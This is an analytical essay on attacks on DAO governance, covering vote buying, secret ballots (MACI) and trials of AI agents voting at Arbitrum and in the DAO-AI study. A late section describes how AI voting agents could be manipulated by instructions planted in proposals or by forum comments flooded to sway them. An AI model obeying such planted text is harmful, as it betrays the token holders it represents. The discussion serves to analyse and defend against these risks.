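At Neutron, each dollar spent gave access to about $465. At Term Labs, each dollar gave access to almost $9,000, if the reported cost is right. At Compound, the votes in favor were worth more than the money at stake.

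### Was Compound attacked?

Compound's Proposal 289 was a plan to invest 499,000 COMP, then worth about $24 million, in a vault run by a group around the large holder Humpy. Members had rejected earlier versions, but this one passed on 28 July 2024 by 682,191 votes to 633,636. The transfer never took place. Within days, Humpy agreed to withdraw the proposal in return for plans for a staking product that would pay part of Compound's income to COMP holders.

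There is a fairly strong case that this was a legitimate use of the rules. The proposal was public, and its code matched its description. Opponents knew about the plan from earlier versions, had the normal time to vote, and turned out in large numbers. Unlike an attacker with $951 of tokens, the buyers also had a strong reason for restraint, because their COMP would have lost value if they had ruined Compound.

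Humpy also had a real grievance, because COMP gave its holders votes but no income. The eventual agreement included a promise to pay income to every holder who staked.

However, the proposal would have put the DAO's money under the control of the people whose votes had approved it. Opponents objected to that control, and the settlement supports their view. The two sides agreed once the plan offered a return to COMP holders in general and no longer handed tokens to Humpy's group, so a return on COMP had not required a private vault.

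One test for a governance attack is whether the proposal would have passed without the votes of the people it would pay. Proposal 289 passed by 48,555 votes, and Humpy's wallets held far more than that, so it would have failed without them. By this test it was an attempted governance attack, even though every vote was valid. But the test is hard to turn into a rule, because a beneficiary could vote from wallets that nobody had linked to the vault.

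A test this strict would also cover conduct that DAOs often tolerate. Messias and colleagues describe how Alameda Research, a trading firm, made three proposals at Compound to let users borrow against WBTC, a token backed by bitcoin. One passed and was carried out. Alameda was among the largest issuers of WBTC and may have profited from the change, but so could any other holder. Balancer, an exchange, had a longer dispute with a large holder whose votes benefited that holder at the exchange's expense. Almost everyone who votes with tokens has money at stake, so self-interest alone is not a sign of an attack. Proposal 289 went further because it moved common assets to the winning side.

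### Control that nobody had to buy

When few enough people vote, a group can gain control of a project without buying any tokens. Abracadabra issued MIM, a token meant to be worth one dollar. In June 2026, a vote with few participants gave "stewardship" of the project to a new group that promised to revive it. White reports in *Abracadabra proposes winding down after string of hacks years ago* that the treasury's wallets sold about $500,000 of MIM within days. In July, wallets controlled by Abracadabra moved about $8.3 million in treasury assets without explanation, some of it to a deposit address at the exchange Binance.

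Nobody has explained who ordered the transfers or what they were for, so the published facts don't establish that this was "treasury looting", as one commentator called it. Abracadabra also already had about $21 million in bad debt after three thefts when the new group arrived.

A later proposal to close the project valued the assets available to back 22 million MIM at $900,000, or about four cents per token. It did not mention the $8.3 million. Two wallets voted on it. MIM holders stood to lose most, but owning MIM gave them no vote, so they depended on a few voters they could not identify.

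### No known AI in the "AI Agent Takeover"

Despite the title of the Neutron proposal, Toon, Antipov and White don't report that an AI system planned the attack, bought the tokens or cast the votes. The published accounts of the other takeovers don't attribute these steps to AI either. Most of the attackers are anonymous, so they may have used AI tools without anyone noticing, but there is no evidence of this.

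An attacker can find a DAO whose votes cost much less than its assets without using AI, because token prices, past turnout and the assets in a contract are public on most blockchains. It is harder to follow hundreds of small projects and understand what a vote in each can do, but AI agents could take over that tedious reading. Members of a DAO can make the same comparison for their own project. At Neutron, they would have found that $113,000 of staked tokens protected $9.4 million.

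## Can votes be bought without buying the tokens?

The attackers at Neutron and Term Labs bought tokens to get votes. A buyer can also pay holders for their votes and let them keep the tokens. This can be far cheaper, and the buyer loses nothing if the token's price falls. In April 2025 someone paid about $10,000 to direct votes attached to $6.5 million of tokens in the DAO of Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results there.

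### Why a small holder gains by selling

A governance token combines a vote with an economic interest in a project, so that the people who decide also bear the consequences. But the vote can easily be sold separately, as Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, explained in *On Collusion* (2019) and *Moving Beyond Coin-Voting Governance* (2021). In his example, a contract accepts deposits of a token, auctions off the votes every day and pays the proceeds to the depositors. The highest bidder gets the votes, while the depositors keep their economic interest.

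Very large holders may stay away, because the votes they sell could be the ones that ruin the project. Small holders have less to fear. Let *D* be the harm that a bad decision does to each holder, *p* the probability that one holder's vote decides the result, and *B* the bribe. Selling the vote costs the holder *D* × *p* on average, so it pays to sell whenever

*B* > *D* × *p*.

If there are *N* holders, the sale costs them *N* × *D* × *p* in total. Any bribe between these two amounts makes the seller better off and the group worse off.

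In *Votes as buy orders*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, Buterin gives an example with 1,000 voters. A proposal would bring an attacker 20,000 points and cost each voter 100. Each vote has a 1 percent chance of being decisive, and the attacker offers 5 points for it. A voter who accepts gains 5 points but loses an average of 1 by making the proposal more likely to pass, and the other 999 voters lose an average of 999 points between them. If everyone accepts, the attacker pays 5,000 points and profits by 15,000, and each voter ends up 95 points worse off.

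As one reader objected, the 1 percent figure depends on how voters expect the others to vote. That makes the problem worse, because if voters expect most others to sell, the chance that a single vote matters falls towards zero, and even a tiny bribe is worth taking. Experts in game theory should also accept the offer, contrary to what another reader thought, if they care only about points and their chance of casting the decisive vote is below 5 percent. The attacker pays them whether or not the proposal passes.

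In the hypothetical DAO with 1,000 tokens, a newcomer had to spend $1,010 on 101 tokens to outvote the regular voters. Suppose the attack would make the $10 tokens worthless and each holder thinks their vote has a 1 percent chance of being decisive. Holders should then accept anything above 10 cents per vote, and the newcomer could buy 101 votes for a little over $10.

The voters could agree to refuse, but *On Collusion* explains why such agreements are unstable. Suppose three people divide a sum of money by majority vote, starting with a third each. A and B can vote to take half each, leaving C with nothing. C can then offer A two thirds and keep one third, which leaves both of them better off. B can respond by offering C two thirds. Whatever the division, two of the three can do better by voting together against the third.

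### Bribes that don't look like bribes

Many token holders are enthusiasts who would be ashamed to take an open bribe. Buterin was more worried about arrangements that nobody involved would call bribery. An exchange can pay interest on deposited tokens and vote with them for its own benefit. It could even attract deposits without paying interest, by charging no fees and offering an unusually good app. Buterin says there is evidence that exchanges have voted with their users' coins on several blockchains.

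A voter can also use financial markets to keep the votes without the economic interest. They can borrow tokens through an ordinary loan, the risk that remained at MakerDAO after the flash-loan fix. Or they can buy tokens while betting that the price will fall, so that the bet offsets any loss on the tokens.

Some DAOs require voters to lock up their tokens for a while, but a contract can lock tokens for many people and give them a tradable substitute. Buterin compares such locks to a newspaper paywall, which people can get around.

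In 2021 Buterin gave three reasons why outright bribes had been so rare. DAO members felt loyal to their communities, large holders had long-term relationships with each other that made them hard to bribe, and the markets for borrowing tokens and trading votes were immature. He expected loyalty to weaken and the markets to mature. Large holders would also have to become less dominant for DAOs to become fairer.

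### Curve and the market for subsidies

The best-known vote markets grew up around Curve, an exchange used mainly for dollar-pegged tokens. To vote there, holders of its CRV token must lock it for up to four years, an arrangement called vote escrow. If a holder locks *L* tokens and *t* years of the lock remain, the voting power is

*L* × *t* / 4.

A holder with 100 CRV gets 100 votes for a four-year lock and 25 for a one-year lock, and the number of votes falls as the lock nears its end. Holders cannot transfer locked tokens, so voters have to live with the results for some time.

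The votes decide, among other things, which of Curve's trading pools receive newly issued CRV. Pools that receive a larger share attract more deposits, so projects whose tokens trade on Curve pay holders to vote for their pools. *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* describes Hidden Hand, a platform for such payments, as a way for projects to maximize the new tokens they receive. Convex, a separate service, locks CRV for depositors and gives them a tradable token in exchange, much like the contract in Buterin's example.

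Buying votes on Curve resembles bidding for a subsidy that the exchange would hand out anyway, because the vote decides who gets it. A pool that attracts deposits is also useful to the exchange. The stakes are higher when votes can elect officials or move treasury funds. In *DAO Discussion*, a thread on Arbitrum's governance forum, one delegate described Arbitrum as one of the first DAOs where people rented out general voting power rather than votes on who gets newly issued tokens.

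### LobbyFi's sales at Arbitrum

LobbyFi lets token holders earn money by delegating their votes to it, and it sells the use of those votes. On 6 April 2025, a user called hitmonlee.eth paid it 5 ETH (about $10,000) for the votes of 19.3 million ARB, Arbitrum's governance token. According to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*, this was more voting power than established delegates such as Wintermute and L2Beat had. The votes went to Joseph Schiarizzi, a candidate for a committee that would oversee spending and transparency.

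The buyer paid about a twentieth of a cent per vote, or 0.15 percent of the price of an ARB token, which was then about 34 cents. The committee post came with a reward of 66 ETH, according to blocmates' *Arbitrum DAO Governance Faces Scrutiny Following Vote Delegation via LobbyFi* (2025), so enough votes to win it would have been worth far more than 5 ETH to a candidate.

Blocmates also reported that the purchase helped Schiarizzi win a seat, but one group of delegates' account in *DAO Discussion* contradicts this. They wrote that twelve candidates competed for three seats and the bought votes lifted him only into the top five. They added that the same votes could have been decisive if there had been five seats.

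Later that year the governance security firm blockful bought LobbyFi's votes for 1.4 ETH and used them to support its own candidacy for Arbitrum's Security Council. The council's twelve members can make emergency changes to the network and veto proposals. In *Governance Security*, blockful called the purchase a stress test and said it would resign if elected. Delegates who had not yet voted then pushed it out of the six winning places.

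Some delegates praised blockful for exposing the risk cheaply. Others objected that a winner who resigned would still leave the council a member short or force it to replace a signer. The governance firm Entropy argued that blockful had created the danger it wanted to study, and that rewarding it would encourage others to do the same. Blockful replied that it had already warned the Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, and had unsuccessfully asked the DAO for a research grant.

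The test provides little evidence about whether delegates would stop a real attacker. They responded to a purchase that blockful had announced within minutes, and one participant pointed out that an attacker might not give any warning.

### Should a DAO allow vote markets?

After the April sale, the Foundation asked delegates what to do about LobbyFi, and many opposed a ban. They argued that holders are free to do what they like with their tokens and that a ban would only push vote buying into private deals. In an open market, they said, everyone could see who had bought the votes and for whom. They also said the market gave passive holders an income and less wealthy contributors a way to be heard. One participant wanted more vote markets, so that competing buyers would push up the price and the DAO could keep part of the profit.

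The case against a ban is strong because a DAO can't see private agreements, but the case for the market itself is weaker. Bought votes raise turnout, but they reflect the buyer's opinion rather than the holders'. Competition might not raise the price much either. By Buterin's reasoning, small holders will accept any offer above their tiny expected loss, so the price rises only if someone bids against the attacker. Each potential defender would have to pay for a benefit that mostly goes to everyone else. Two people in the blockful thread also suspected that LobbyFi had opened its sales just before the buyers bought, which would have left rivals little time to bid.

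Critics in *DAO Discussion* were most concerned about legitimacy. If people suspect that a candidate's supporters bought the seat, they may not accept the committee's decisions, even if the candidate is competent. A DAO is also less secure if renting votes costs much less than buying or borrowing tokens.

Delegates proposed several remedies:

- A limit on how many votes a voter can give to one candidate. With a limit of 10 million in the April election, LobbyFi's account would have had to give the rest of its votes to other candidates. A buyer could get around this by using several accounts.
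- Payments to holders who stake their tokens or take part in governance, so that LobbyFi would have to compete with another source of income.
- More voting power for active delegates, for instance from tokens in the treasury, so that 20 million votes would rarely be decisive.
- An extension of the code of conduct, which expected candidates who voted for themselves to support others equally. A buyer could not have complied in April, because LobbyFi's system did not allow split votes. Someone would also have to find out who was behind an anonymous purchase.

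In *Votes as buy orders*, Buterin proposes making bad votes expensive. If a proposal passed, anyone who voted for it would have to offer for a week to buy as many additional tokens as they voted with, at 80 percent of the current price. Opponents could then sell to the winners if the decision made the price collapse. Readers replied that an attacker could still take up to 20 percent of the DAO's value before the offer helped opponents, and that honest voters would have to tie up money to vote.

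### Dark DAOs

Buying votes in political elections is usually hard for three reasons, according to Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018). Vote buying is generally a crime, a secret ballot prevents the buyer from checking how the seller voted, and the seller has no guarantee that the buyer will pay. On a blockchain, the parties can hide behind pseudonyms, anyone can look up the votes, and a smart contract can guarantee the payment.

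A vote-buying contract on a public blockchain is visible, though, so members can usually count the bought votes, at least afterwards. A Dark DAO, Hacking Distributed's name for a decentralized cartel that buys votes in secret, would remove that protection. It would use trusted execution environments, sealed parts of processors that run code their operators cannot read or alter, so buyers and sellers could rely on a deal without trusting each other. Perhaps not even its creator would know how many members it had or how much money they had pledged.

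The votes would not reveal the agreement, since they would come from real holders' accounts and carry valid signatures. The agreement would exist off the blockchain, where validators could neither see nor block it. A cartel that failed to attract enough members could choose not to act, and nobody would find out that it had existed. Holders who don't normally vote would be the easiest to recruit, so turnout might rise suddenly, but a successful honest campaign would have the same effect.

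Even a fake Dark DAO could do damage. Someone who expects to lose a vote could use one to offer bribes in the other side's name and discredit its victory.

Hacking Distributed described what such a cartel could do but did not report finding one. It said flaws in the hardware could expose the scheme, but expected attacks on such hardware to become more expensive. A lack of known cases would be only weak evidence of safety, because a successful Dark DAO would look like an ordinary majority. Limiting each person to one vote would not prevent vote buying, since a verified human can sell a vote too.

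### How a secret ballot can deter buyers

The main defense is a ballot that prevents voters from proving how they voted, a property called receipt-freeness. Hiding votes from the public doesn't guarantee this. Some early electronic voting systems gave voters cryptographic proof of how they had voted, and the researchers Benaloh and Tuinstra pointed out that vote buyers could use that proof too.

Buterin proposed a receipt-free system for blockchains in *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*, usually shortened to MACI. An operator, also called the coordinator, counts the votes. In the original design, a vote has four stages:

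1. **Sign-up.** A smart contract keeps a registry of the voters' public keys. Before admitting a key, existing participants are supposed to check that it belongs to a legitimate voter who personally controls it. The voter pays a deposit, which anyone else who gets hold of the private key can take.
2. **Voting.** Voters sign their choices and encrypt them so that only the operator can read them. They publish the encrypted messages on the blockchain, where everyone can see that a message exists but not what is in it.
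3. **Key changes.** At any time during the vote, a voter can send another encrypted message that replaces the old key with a new one. From then on, the operator must ignore anything signed with the old key.
4. **Tally.** The operator decrypts the messages, processes them in the order in which they appear on the blockchain and publishes the result. A zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that a statement is true, shows that the operator followed the rules and left out no valid vote.

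Suppose a voter has promised to sell a yes vote. She secretly changes her key, then signs a yes vote with the old key and shows it to the buyer. The buyer can confirm that this message is on the blockchain but cannot tell that it has no effect. She then uses the new key to vote no. Since any seller could do this, a buyer has little reason to pay.

A voter could give the buyer her key, but the buyer could then take her deposit. The buyer would also have to change the key before she did, and would not know whether she had already replaced it.

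### What MACI leaves to trust

The operator can read every vote, so a dishonest operator could remove the protection against bribery by telling a buyer how people voted. If the underlying cryptography is sound, the operator cannot falsify the count, because the proof would fail. Buterin suggests dividing the operator's role among several parties so that no single one could expose the votes. With only one operator, voters also depend on it to publish a result, because nobody else can decrypt the messages.

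MACI does not stop people from selling whole accounts. If a voter's key sits inside sealed hardware that allows only certain uses, a buyer can control the votes without learning the key, and the seller can't secretly replace it. Similarly, a company that creates accounts for its customers can keep the keys and vote in the customers' names, and Buterin noted in 2019 that secret ballots would make this undetectable. The only remedy he saw was to issue keys in person and have people replace them immediately.

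Another weakness is that buyers can bribe whole groups of voters. *MACI and group bribe attacks* proposes filling the registry with dummy accounts that have no voting weight. Only the operator and the registry's maintainer would know which accounts were real, so buyers would waste money on dummies and bribery would become more expensive. However, the operator would also have to keep secret which accounts were real.

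Token holders' votes differ in size, so a published total can reveal how one of them voted, a difficulty that an election with equal votes doesn't have. Suppose one holder in the hypothetical DAO has 37 tokens and everyone else has a multiple of ten. If the published result is 157 votes in favor and 120 against, that holder must have voted in favor, and a vote buyer can use the total as proof. Large holders' votes are especially easy to identify, and at Compound about three voters cast half the votes on an average proposal.

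Secret ballots would also hide delegates' votes from the token holders who delegated to them, so holders could no longer withdraw a delegation because of how the delegate voted. Secrecy wouldn't stop holders from delegating to a service like LobbyFi. The service would find it harder to prove to buyers that it had voted as promised, but buyers might trust its reputation. People who borrow or buy tokens don't need such proof, because they cast the votes themselves.

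Despite these limits, Buterin again proposed anonymous voting with MACI in February 2026, according to Crypto News Navigator. He had argued on the research forum that a system doesn't need to defeat every trick, such as a camera pointed at the voter's screen, because most of the benefit comes from stopping bribes that work entirely online.

### Automated buyers and sellers

Little published research considers AI agents in vote markets. Xia and colleagues found isolated studies of AI in governance, but no unified account of the security problems that arise when agents take part. The reports on LobbyFi's two sales do not attribute either purchase to an AI agent.

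Buterin's argument is nevertheless a reason to think agents might make such markets larger. Few people would spend ten minutes selling a vote for 10 cents, even if they would come out ahead. An agent that manages a wallet could accept thousands of such offers with almost no effort. It would also lack the loyalty to a community that Buterin considered a protection, though its owner could tell it not to sell. Nobody has yet measured whether agents behave this way.

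*Quadratic Voting and Collusion* raises a problem for secret ballots, which deter vote buying because a seller can take the money and then vote differently. If two agents can accurately predict each other's decisions, the buyer can know in advance how the seller will vote and doesn't need proof of the vote afterward. The post mentions FairBot, a program from game theory that cooperates if it can prove that the other side will cooperate.

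This objection is theoretical, and today's agents may not be predictable enough for it to matter. The buyer would also have to know that the program it examined was the one casting the vote. The post's second objection, which doesn't depend on AI, is that people often keep their side of a bargain even when they could cheat without being caught, so some bribes would work even under a secret ballot.

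An agent that keeps its key in a trusted execution environment would be a more immediate problem for MACI. Its owner might be unable to extract or replace the key, and MACI's key changes cannot handle that case. The original sign-up rule requires voters to be able to print out their key, which should keep such an agent out of the registry. But the rule is only a social norm, and somebody would have to check each voter.

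## What have AI agents done in DAO votes so far?

The best-documented trial of AI agents as voters took place at Arbitrum, the DAO where LobbyFi sold votes. In 2025, more than a hundred agents shared control of 7 million ARB from the DAO's treasury. The DAO had lent out the votes attached to those tokens to give people with few tokens a say, and it had not agreed to let agents cast them. Apart from this and smaller trials, most of the evidence comes from a simulation of past votes and from plans.

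### A pool for people with few tokens

*Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool*, which 404 DAO proposed in April 2024, asked Arbitrum's voters to delegate 7 million ARB for one year to a pool run by the team Event Horizon. The pool was meant to attract small holders, such as people with $500 of ARB. Members would get a free pass that they could not sell, and all 7 million votes would go to whichever option won among them. Event Horizon called this implicit delegation, because members who didn't vote left their share of the voting power to those who did.

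Software copied each Arbitrum proposal into the pool, closed the pool's vote 24 hours before Arbitrum's ended and submitted the winning choice. A committee of five could veto that choice during those 24 hours.

The plan won 99.7 percent of the votes in an off-chain poll. The grant for Event Horizon's team had grown from 50,000 to 200,000 ARB before the on-chain vote, according to the *Arbitrum Token Flow Report* (2024). Arbitrum then replaced the committee with its Multisig Support Service (MSS), a group that jointly controlled many of the DAO's wallets. The MSS held the 7 million tokens, so Event Horizon could vote with them but not spend them.

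In the forum thread *Delegate to a public access, public good citizen enfranchisement pool*, the delegate group SEEDGov called the delegation a controlled experiment because its 7 million votes were only about 7 percent of the on-chain quorum. An opponent objected that the pool's members didn't need to own any ARB and so had nothing to lose from a bad decision.

Event Horizon had hoped for a few thousand voters per proposal, but in its mid-term report it put the average for the first six months at 10 to 15. With 15 voters, eight could direct all 7 million votes. At ARB's April 2025 price of about 34 cents, buying that many votes on the market would have cost $2.4 million.

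### From people to agents

About halfway through the year, someone exploited this with a Sybil attack, in which one party opens many accounts to pose as many participants. Event Horizon suspected one of Arbitrum's own delegates of trolling. It responded in part by routing every vote through the AI agents it had just launched.

A user sets up an agent in less than two minutes by answering a few questions. The agent reads each proposal and its forum discussion, votes according to the user's preferences and records its reasons. The user can see in advance how the agent will vote and can tell it in a chat to vote differently, but otherwise it votes on its own.

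The number of votes in the pool rose quickly:

| Period or proposal | Votes in the pool | How members voted |
|---|---|---|
| First six months, average | 10 to 15 | directly |
| Around the Sybil attack, early 2025 | about 30 | partly through agents |
| A grant program, 2025 | 96 | through agents |
| Cut in the pool's own votes, mid-2025 | 218 | through agents |
| Transfer of 8,500 ETH, September 2025 | 381 | through agents |

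When it announced the change, Event Horizon argued that 1,000 agents representing 1,000 people with 95 percent accuracy are clearly better than ten people representing themselves perfectly, and that there is no inherent virtue in a human casting the vote. The argument has some force, but the 95 percent figure was an illustration, not a measurement. Event Horizon planned to ask users whether they agreed with their agents' votes, and to treat continued use as a sign of satisfaction. Under the second test, someone who set up an agent in two minutes and forgot about it would count as satisfied.

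Even 95 percent accuracy helps only if the agents make different mistakes. Suppose 520 of 1,000 users favor a proposal and 480 oppose it. If the errors are spread evenly, about 518 agents vote yes and the proposal passes. If the same 50 errors all turn a yes into a no, as could happen with agents built on the same model, it fails by 470 to 530. A few months later, Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]* listed how little the agents differed from one another among the greatest limitations of the approach. It found that written instructions changed their reasoning only subtly, and that larger differences required further training of the model.

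The published voting records show large majorities with some dissent. The grant program in the table received 79 votes in favor and 17 against. On a plan to support young projects through peer groups, Event Horizon grouped 78 of the supporting votes under a single rationale, while 12 opponents wanted measures that would benefit the token more directly. We would expect such splits if the agents took some notice of their users' preferences. The agents also produced a feedback report on a plan to lower Arbitrum's quorum. It included a simulated debate between "Alice" and "Bob", who agreed that the change should expire unless voters renewed it.

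The new system also let its operator, Event Horizon, read every user's conversations and freeze groups of agents that looked suspicious. Event Horizon acknowledged that this was more centralized but thought it justified because members had paid nothing for their votes. To reassure the DAO, it also offered to make the pool abstain in any close vote that the pool was likely to decide. That would have protected Arbitrum from the pool, but it would have left the small voters without influence in the only votes where they could have made a difference.

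### How Arbitrum took the votes back

Objections began as soon as Event Horizon announced the change. In the thread *Event Horizon Updates*, one delegate called it "simply unacceptable" to replace, without asking, what the DAO had approved. By this delegate's count, an average of 16 people had voted per proposal, and many of them were already delegates. Even the latest totals of 80 to 90 were far below the 2,600 that Event Horizon had predicted. The delegate concluded instead from the low turnout that most people didn't want to take part in governance, even when they could help direct 7 million votes.

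L2BEAT, a research group and one of Arbitrum's larger delegates, put the matter to a vote in May 2025. L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* called the switch to agents a good approach, but one that the DAO should have approved. By then the pool was the 19th-largest delegate. Voters could leave the pool with 7 million ARB, cut that to 100,000, or take it all back. L2BEAT thought 100,000 was enough for a meaningful trial but too little to swing a vote. Event Horizon supported the proposal and left the amount to the delegates.

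Most comments were about consent rather than how the agents had voted. Several delegates who liked the experiment still wanted it to be smaller, because a team had received votes for one purpose and used them for another. SEEDGov, which had supported the original plan, asked who was controlling the 187 agents now active, since barely 18 people had voted in December.

The vote ended on 5 June 2025. The cut to 100,000 won with 139.13 million ARB, or 69.8 percent, according to L2BEAT's *Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*. Another 15.84 million ARB backed taking everything back, fewer than 1 million backed no change, and 43.45 million abstained. According to an update in L2BEAT's forum thread, the MSS had started returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury.

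The pool had also voted on whether to cut its own voting power, with 189 of 218 votes for the cut and 25 for keeping all 7 million. The agents' willingness to give up almost 99 percent of their power is somewhat reassuring, but their operator had publicly endorsed the cut, and most comments on the forum they were reading favored it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how they would vote if their operator wanted to keep the power, or if a proposal would harm the people they represent.

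Accounts differ on how the trial ended. Shreves, in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, writes that the delegation expired around September 2025 and that the community chose not to renew it. This omits the June vote, which had already removed nearly all the voting power, and gets the end date wrong. The pool was still voting on Arbitrum proposals at the end of September, when it voted 317 to 64 in favor of transferring 8,500 ETH from the treasury (chvax.eth, in *[ARBITRUM] Transfer 8,500 ETH from the Treasury to ATMC's ETH Treasury Strategies*). The Arbitrum Foundation's *MSS handover reporting* (2026) shows the remaining 100,000 ARB still in Event Horizon's wallet on 1 April 2026. The tokens were back in the treasury by the end of that June, well after the agreed year had ended.

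The MSS, which held a veto over the pool, lost that role sooner. Its budget was running out, and delegates were deciding whether to close it in the same week as the vote on the pool (GFX Labs, 2025). The DAO closed it, and the Foundation took over its wallets. A veto over agents is a weak safeguard if the DAO can stop paying the people who hold it while the agents continue to vote.

### Agents as a source of quorum

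One delegate, JoJo, disliked the idea of agents in governance but at first wanted to leave the 7 million ARB with them. Arbitrum was struggling to meet its quorum for constitutional changes and was about to lower it from 5 to 4.5 percent of the tokens that could vote. JoJo calculated that removing Event Horizon's votes would cancel out about a quarter of the benefit of lowering the quorum, since its pool always voted, whatever the merits of its choices. JoJo later decided that the quorum was a separate problem and supported cutting the delegation.

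Others shared the concern. The governance firm Entropy supported a smaller delegation but abstained because it thought the DAO should have waited a week for the quorum vote to end. FranklinDAO, another delegate, proposed giving the tokens to people who had taken part in at least 75 percent of recent votes, up to 500,000 ARB each.

A quorum is supposed to show that enough token holders care about a decision. If an agent always votes with treasury tokens, those votes count toward the quorum without any more holders taking part. Suppose the hypothetical DAO, which has a quorum of 40 votes, lends 20 treasury tokens to an agent that votes on everything. Any proposal the agent supports then needs only 20 votes from members to reach the quorum. The DAO may also come to depend on the agent. If proposals can no longer pass without the agent's votes, its operator can block decisions by withholding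 them, and members will find it hard to take the tokens back. Arbitrum did not depend on agents' votes in this way, but JoJo's first reaction shows how a DAO could come to do so even if its delegates don't trust the agents.

### Would an agent have voted as the DAO did?

Event Horizon never published a measure of how well its agents voted. *DAO-AI*, a study from Columbia University and IBM, tested a single agent, which cast no real votes, on 3,383 past proposals from Aave, Uniswap, Lido, Balancer, Arbitrum, 1inch, Metis and Aura.

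For each proposal, one tool collected the text, the options and the voting record from Snapshot. Three others analyzed the tone of the forum discussion, how the vote developed, and changes in the token's price and the assets held in the project. A language model then had to choose the option that would maximize the organization's long-term growth and explain its choice. Its instructions were to treat the running tally only as a data point. The model was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have far surpassed, so its results don't show what current agents can do.

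The main score was the share of proposals on which the agent chose the option that won. Another measured how much of the voting power agreed with the agent. If *w* is a voter's voting power, the agreement on one proposal is

*A* = (Σ *w* over voters who chose the agent's option) / (Σ *w* over all voters).

If the hypothetical DAO's vote splits 94 to 6 and the agent sides with the 94, *A* is 0.94. The study calculated a third score the same way, but counted each voter once, regardless of tokens. For comparison, it also calculated how often people who had voted at least five times picked the winning option.

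The agent's votes matched 92.5 percent of the outcomes, compared with 76.6 percent for the average human voter. On average, the agent agreed with 91 percent of voters, whether counted individually or by voting power.

These numbers overstate the agent's performance because most DAO votes are one-sided. The winning option received 94 percent of the voting power on average, with a median of 99 percent. An agent that almost always votes for proposed changes will usually be on the winning side. About 86 percent of the proposals called for a change, and the agent matched the outcome on nearly 98 percent of those. It matched the outcome on only about 59 percent of the rest, barely more than the human voters did.

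On 156 contested proposals, the winning option had at most 60 percent of the voting power. The agent matched the outcome on 54.2 percent of these, including 58.1 percent of those with a yes-or-no choice and 42.1 percent of those with more options. *DAO-AI* concludes that the agent keeps its advantage over typical human voters under stricter conditions, but it gives no human score for the contested votes. The voters who agreed with the agent made up 66.8 percent of all voters but held only 45.3 percent of the tokens, so the agent tended to side with the many small voters against the large ones.

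The study also measured how often token prices rose after votes. They rose after 46 to 52 percent of the decisions that the agent supported, compared with 46 to 48 percent of all the decisions that voters adopted. These figures exclude a small group of multiple-choice votes, where the agent did worse. The comparison is weak evidence of whether the agent chose better than the voters, because they chose the same option more than 90 percent of the time.

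### Agreement is not resistance

None of these scores measures whether someone could trick the agent, and an agent can raise its score by being tricked. Because the scores depend on matching the outcome, an agent would have scored higher by joining Tornado Cash's members in approving the proposal with the misleading description, or by voting for the "AI Agent Takeover" proposal that won on Neutron. By the same measure, people paid to check proposals are wrong whenever they vote no and lose.

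The tested agent would also have struggled to notice the deception, because it read the titles, descriptions and options of Snapshot polls but not the function calls that a voting contract would carry out.

Past proposals may also be easier for agents to judge than future ones, because they were written for people. Someone facing a vote dominated by agents could write for the model instead, by planting instructions in a proposal or filling the forum with friendly comments to change the measured tone. *DAO-AI* compared the agent's choices before and after the agent could see the discussion and the tallies. Its choices changed on 134 proposals, about 4 percent, and its agreement with the outcomes rose slightly, from 91.7 to 92.5 percent. This shows that its choices were stable when the added information was honest. A test of manipulation would add false information and count how many votes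 changed, but *DAO-AI* leaves tests with adversarial prompts to future work.

Arbitrum's delegates saw the same gap when they discussed the *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*. One group wrote that nobody clearly understood how attackers might exploit language models, so giving the models much voting power was an unwarranted risk. Another participant asked for a way to rate agents' behavior. Researchers have since begun to test proposed personal AI delegates, each of which would vote on behalf of one person.

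### NEAR's plans and two closures

The blockchain NEAR plans to go further, moving from AI assistants to AI delegates and finally to an "AI CEO", according to Shreves, writing in spring 2026. By then, NEAR's governance system, House of Stake, was running on the live network, funded by new tokens equal to 0.5 percent of the supply each year. Shreves calls it a credible experiment in introducing AI step by step but reports no votes by AI delegates there, so it does not yet provide evidence of how such delegates behave.

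In the thread on Event Horizon's plans, x23.ai, a company that summarized proposals and tracked delegates in 29 DAOs, raised a different risk. It warned that a single company could capture Arbitrum's AI governance if it received most of the delegated tokens. It recommended following Optimism, a rival network that had chosen several teams, including x23.ai, to develop AI delegates in parallel. Event Horizon answered that it was a development team and didn't want to run a grants competition. As a possible competitor, x23.ai had an interest in the outcome, but several delegates with no product to sell made the same point.

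x23.ai shut down on 21 September 2025. Shreves quotes its explanation that it would turn to products with "healthier unit economics". Tally also shut down, in March 2026. It was the voting website for Arbitrum, Uniswap, ENS and more than 500 other projects. Its chief executive said that "Gensler and Biden were just better for crypto", referring to the former head of the US securities regulator and the former president. Shreves explains that many DAOs had paid for governance tools partly to protect themselves against that regulator, and lost interest when it eased its pressure. Proposal summaries and voting pages are also hard to charge for, and selling anything to a DAO can require a vote.

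The two companies' closures show that few DAOs would pay for such services. Neither company closed because an agent had voted badly, and Tally was not mainly an AI company. The closures matter for security because they leave fewer services. Shreves points out that Agora, which merged with another provider in January 2025, now handles the governance of more than $30 billion in assets. If many people and agents read proposals through the same service, an error or manipulation there can affect all of them.

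### How many agents vote?

There is no reliable count of AI agents in DAO votes, and the large numbers people cite measure other things. The asset manager VanEck forecast a million AI agents on blockchains by the end of 2025, a figure sometimes misreported as a count. The forecast covered on-chain activity in general, not voting specifically. Shreves reports that a project called Quack AI has more than 2 million holders of its "Governance Passport", but these holders are not necessarily agents and may not have voted.

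Dollar totals can also mislead. Shreves credits Event Horizon's agents with $204 million in votes. In a profile on Uniswap's forum, Event Horizon claims more than $500 million of voting power across about 700 proposals in nine DAOs, which averages about $700,000 per proposal. Event Horizon evidently counts the same tokens again at every vote, and its total must include votes from before it used agents, since it had already reported 250 proposals by April 2024.

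The kind of program that votes also matters. Event Horizon's original software added up its members' choices and submitted the result, which took no language model. With 7 million ARB, it was already one of Arbitrum's largest voters. Its behavior was entirely predictable, and the danger came from whoever could win the vote inside the pool. The Sybil attack exploited this weakness with many accounts and required no intelligence. Airdrop bots, which are also simple programs, open accounts to collect free tokens. They may inflate a count of active accounts without ever expressing a view on a proposal.

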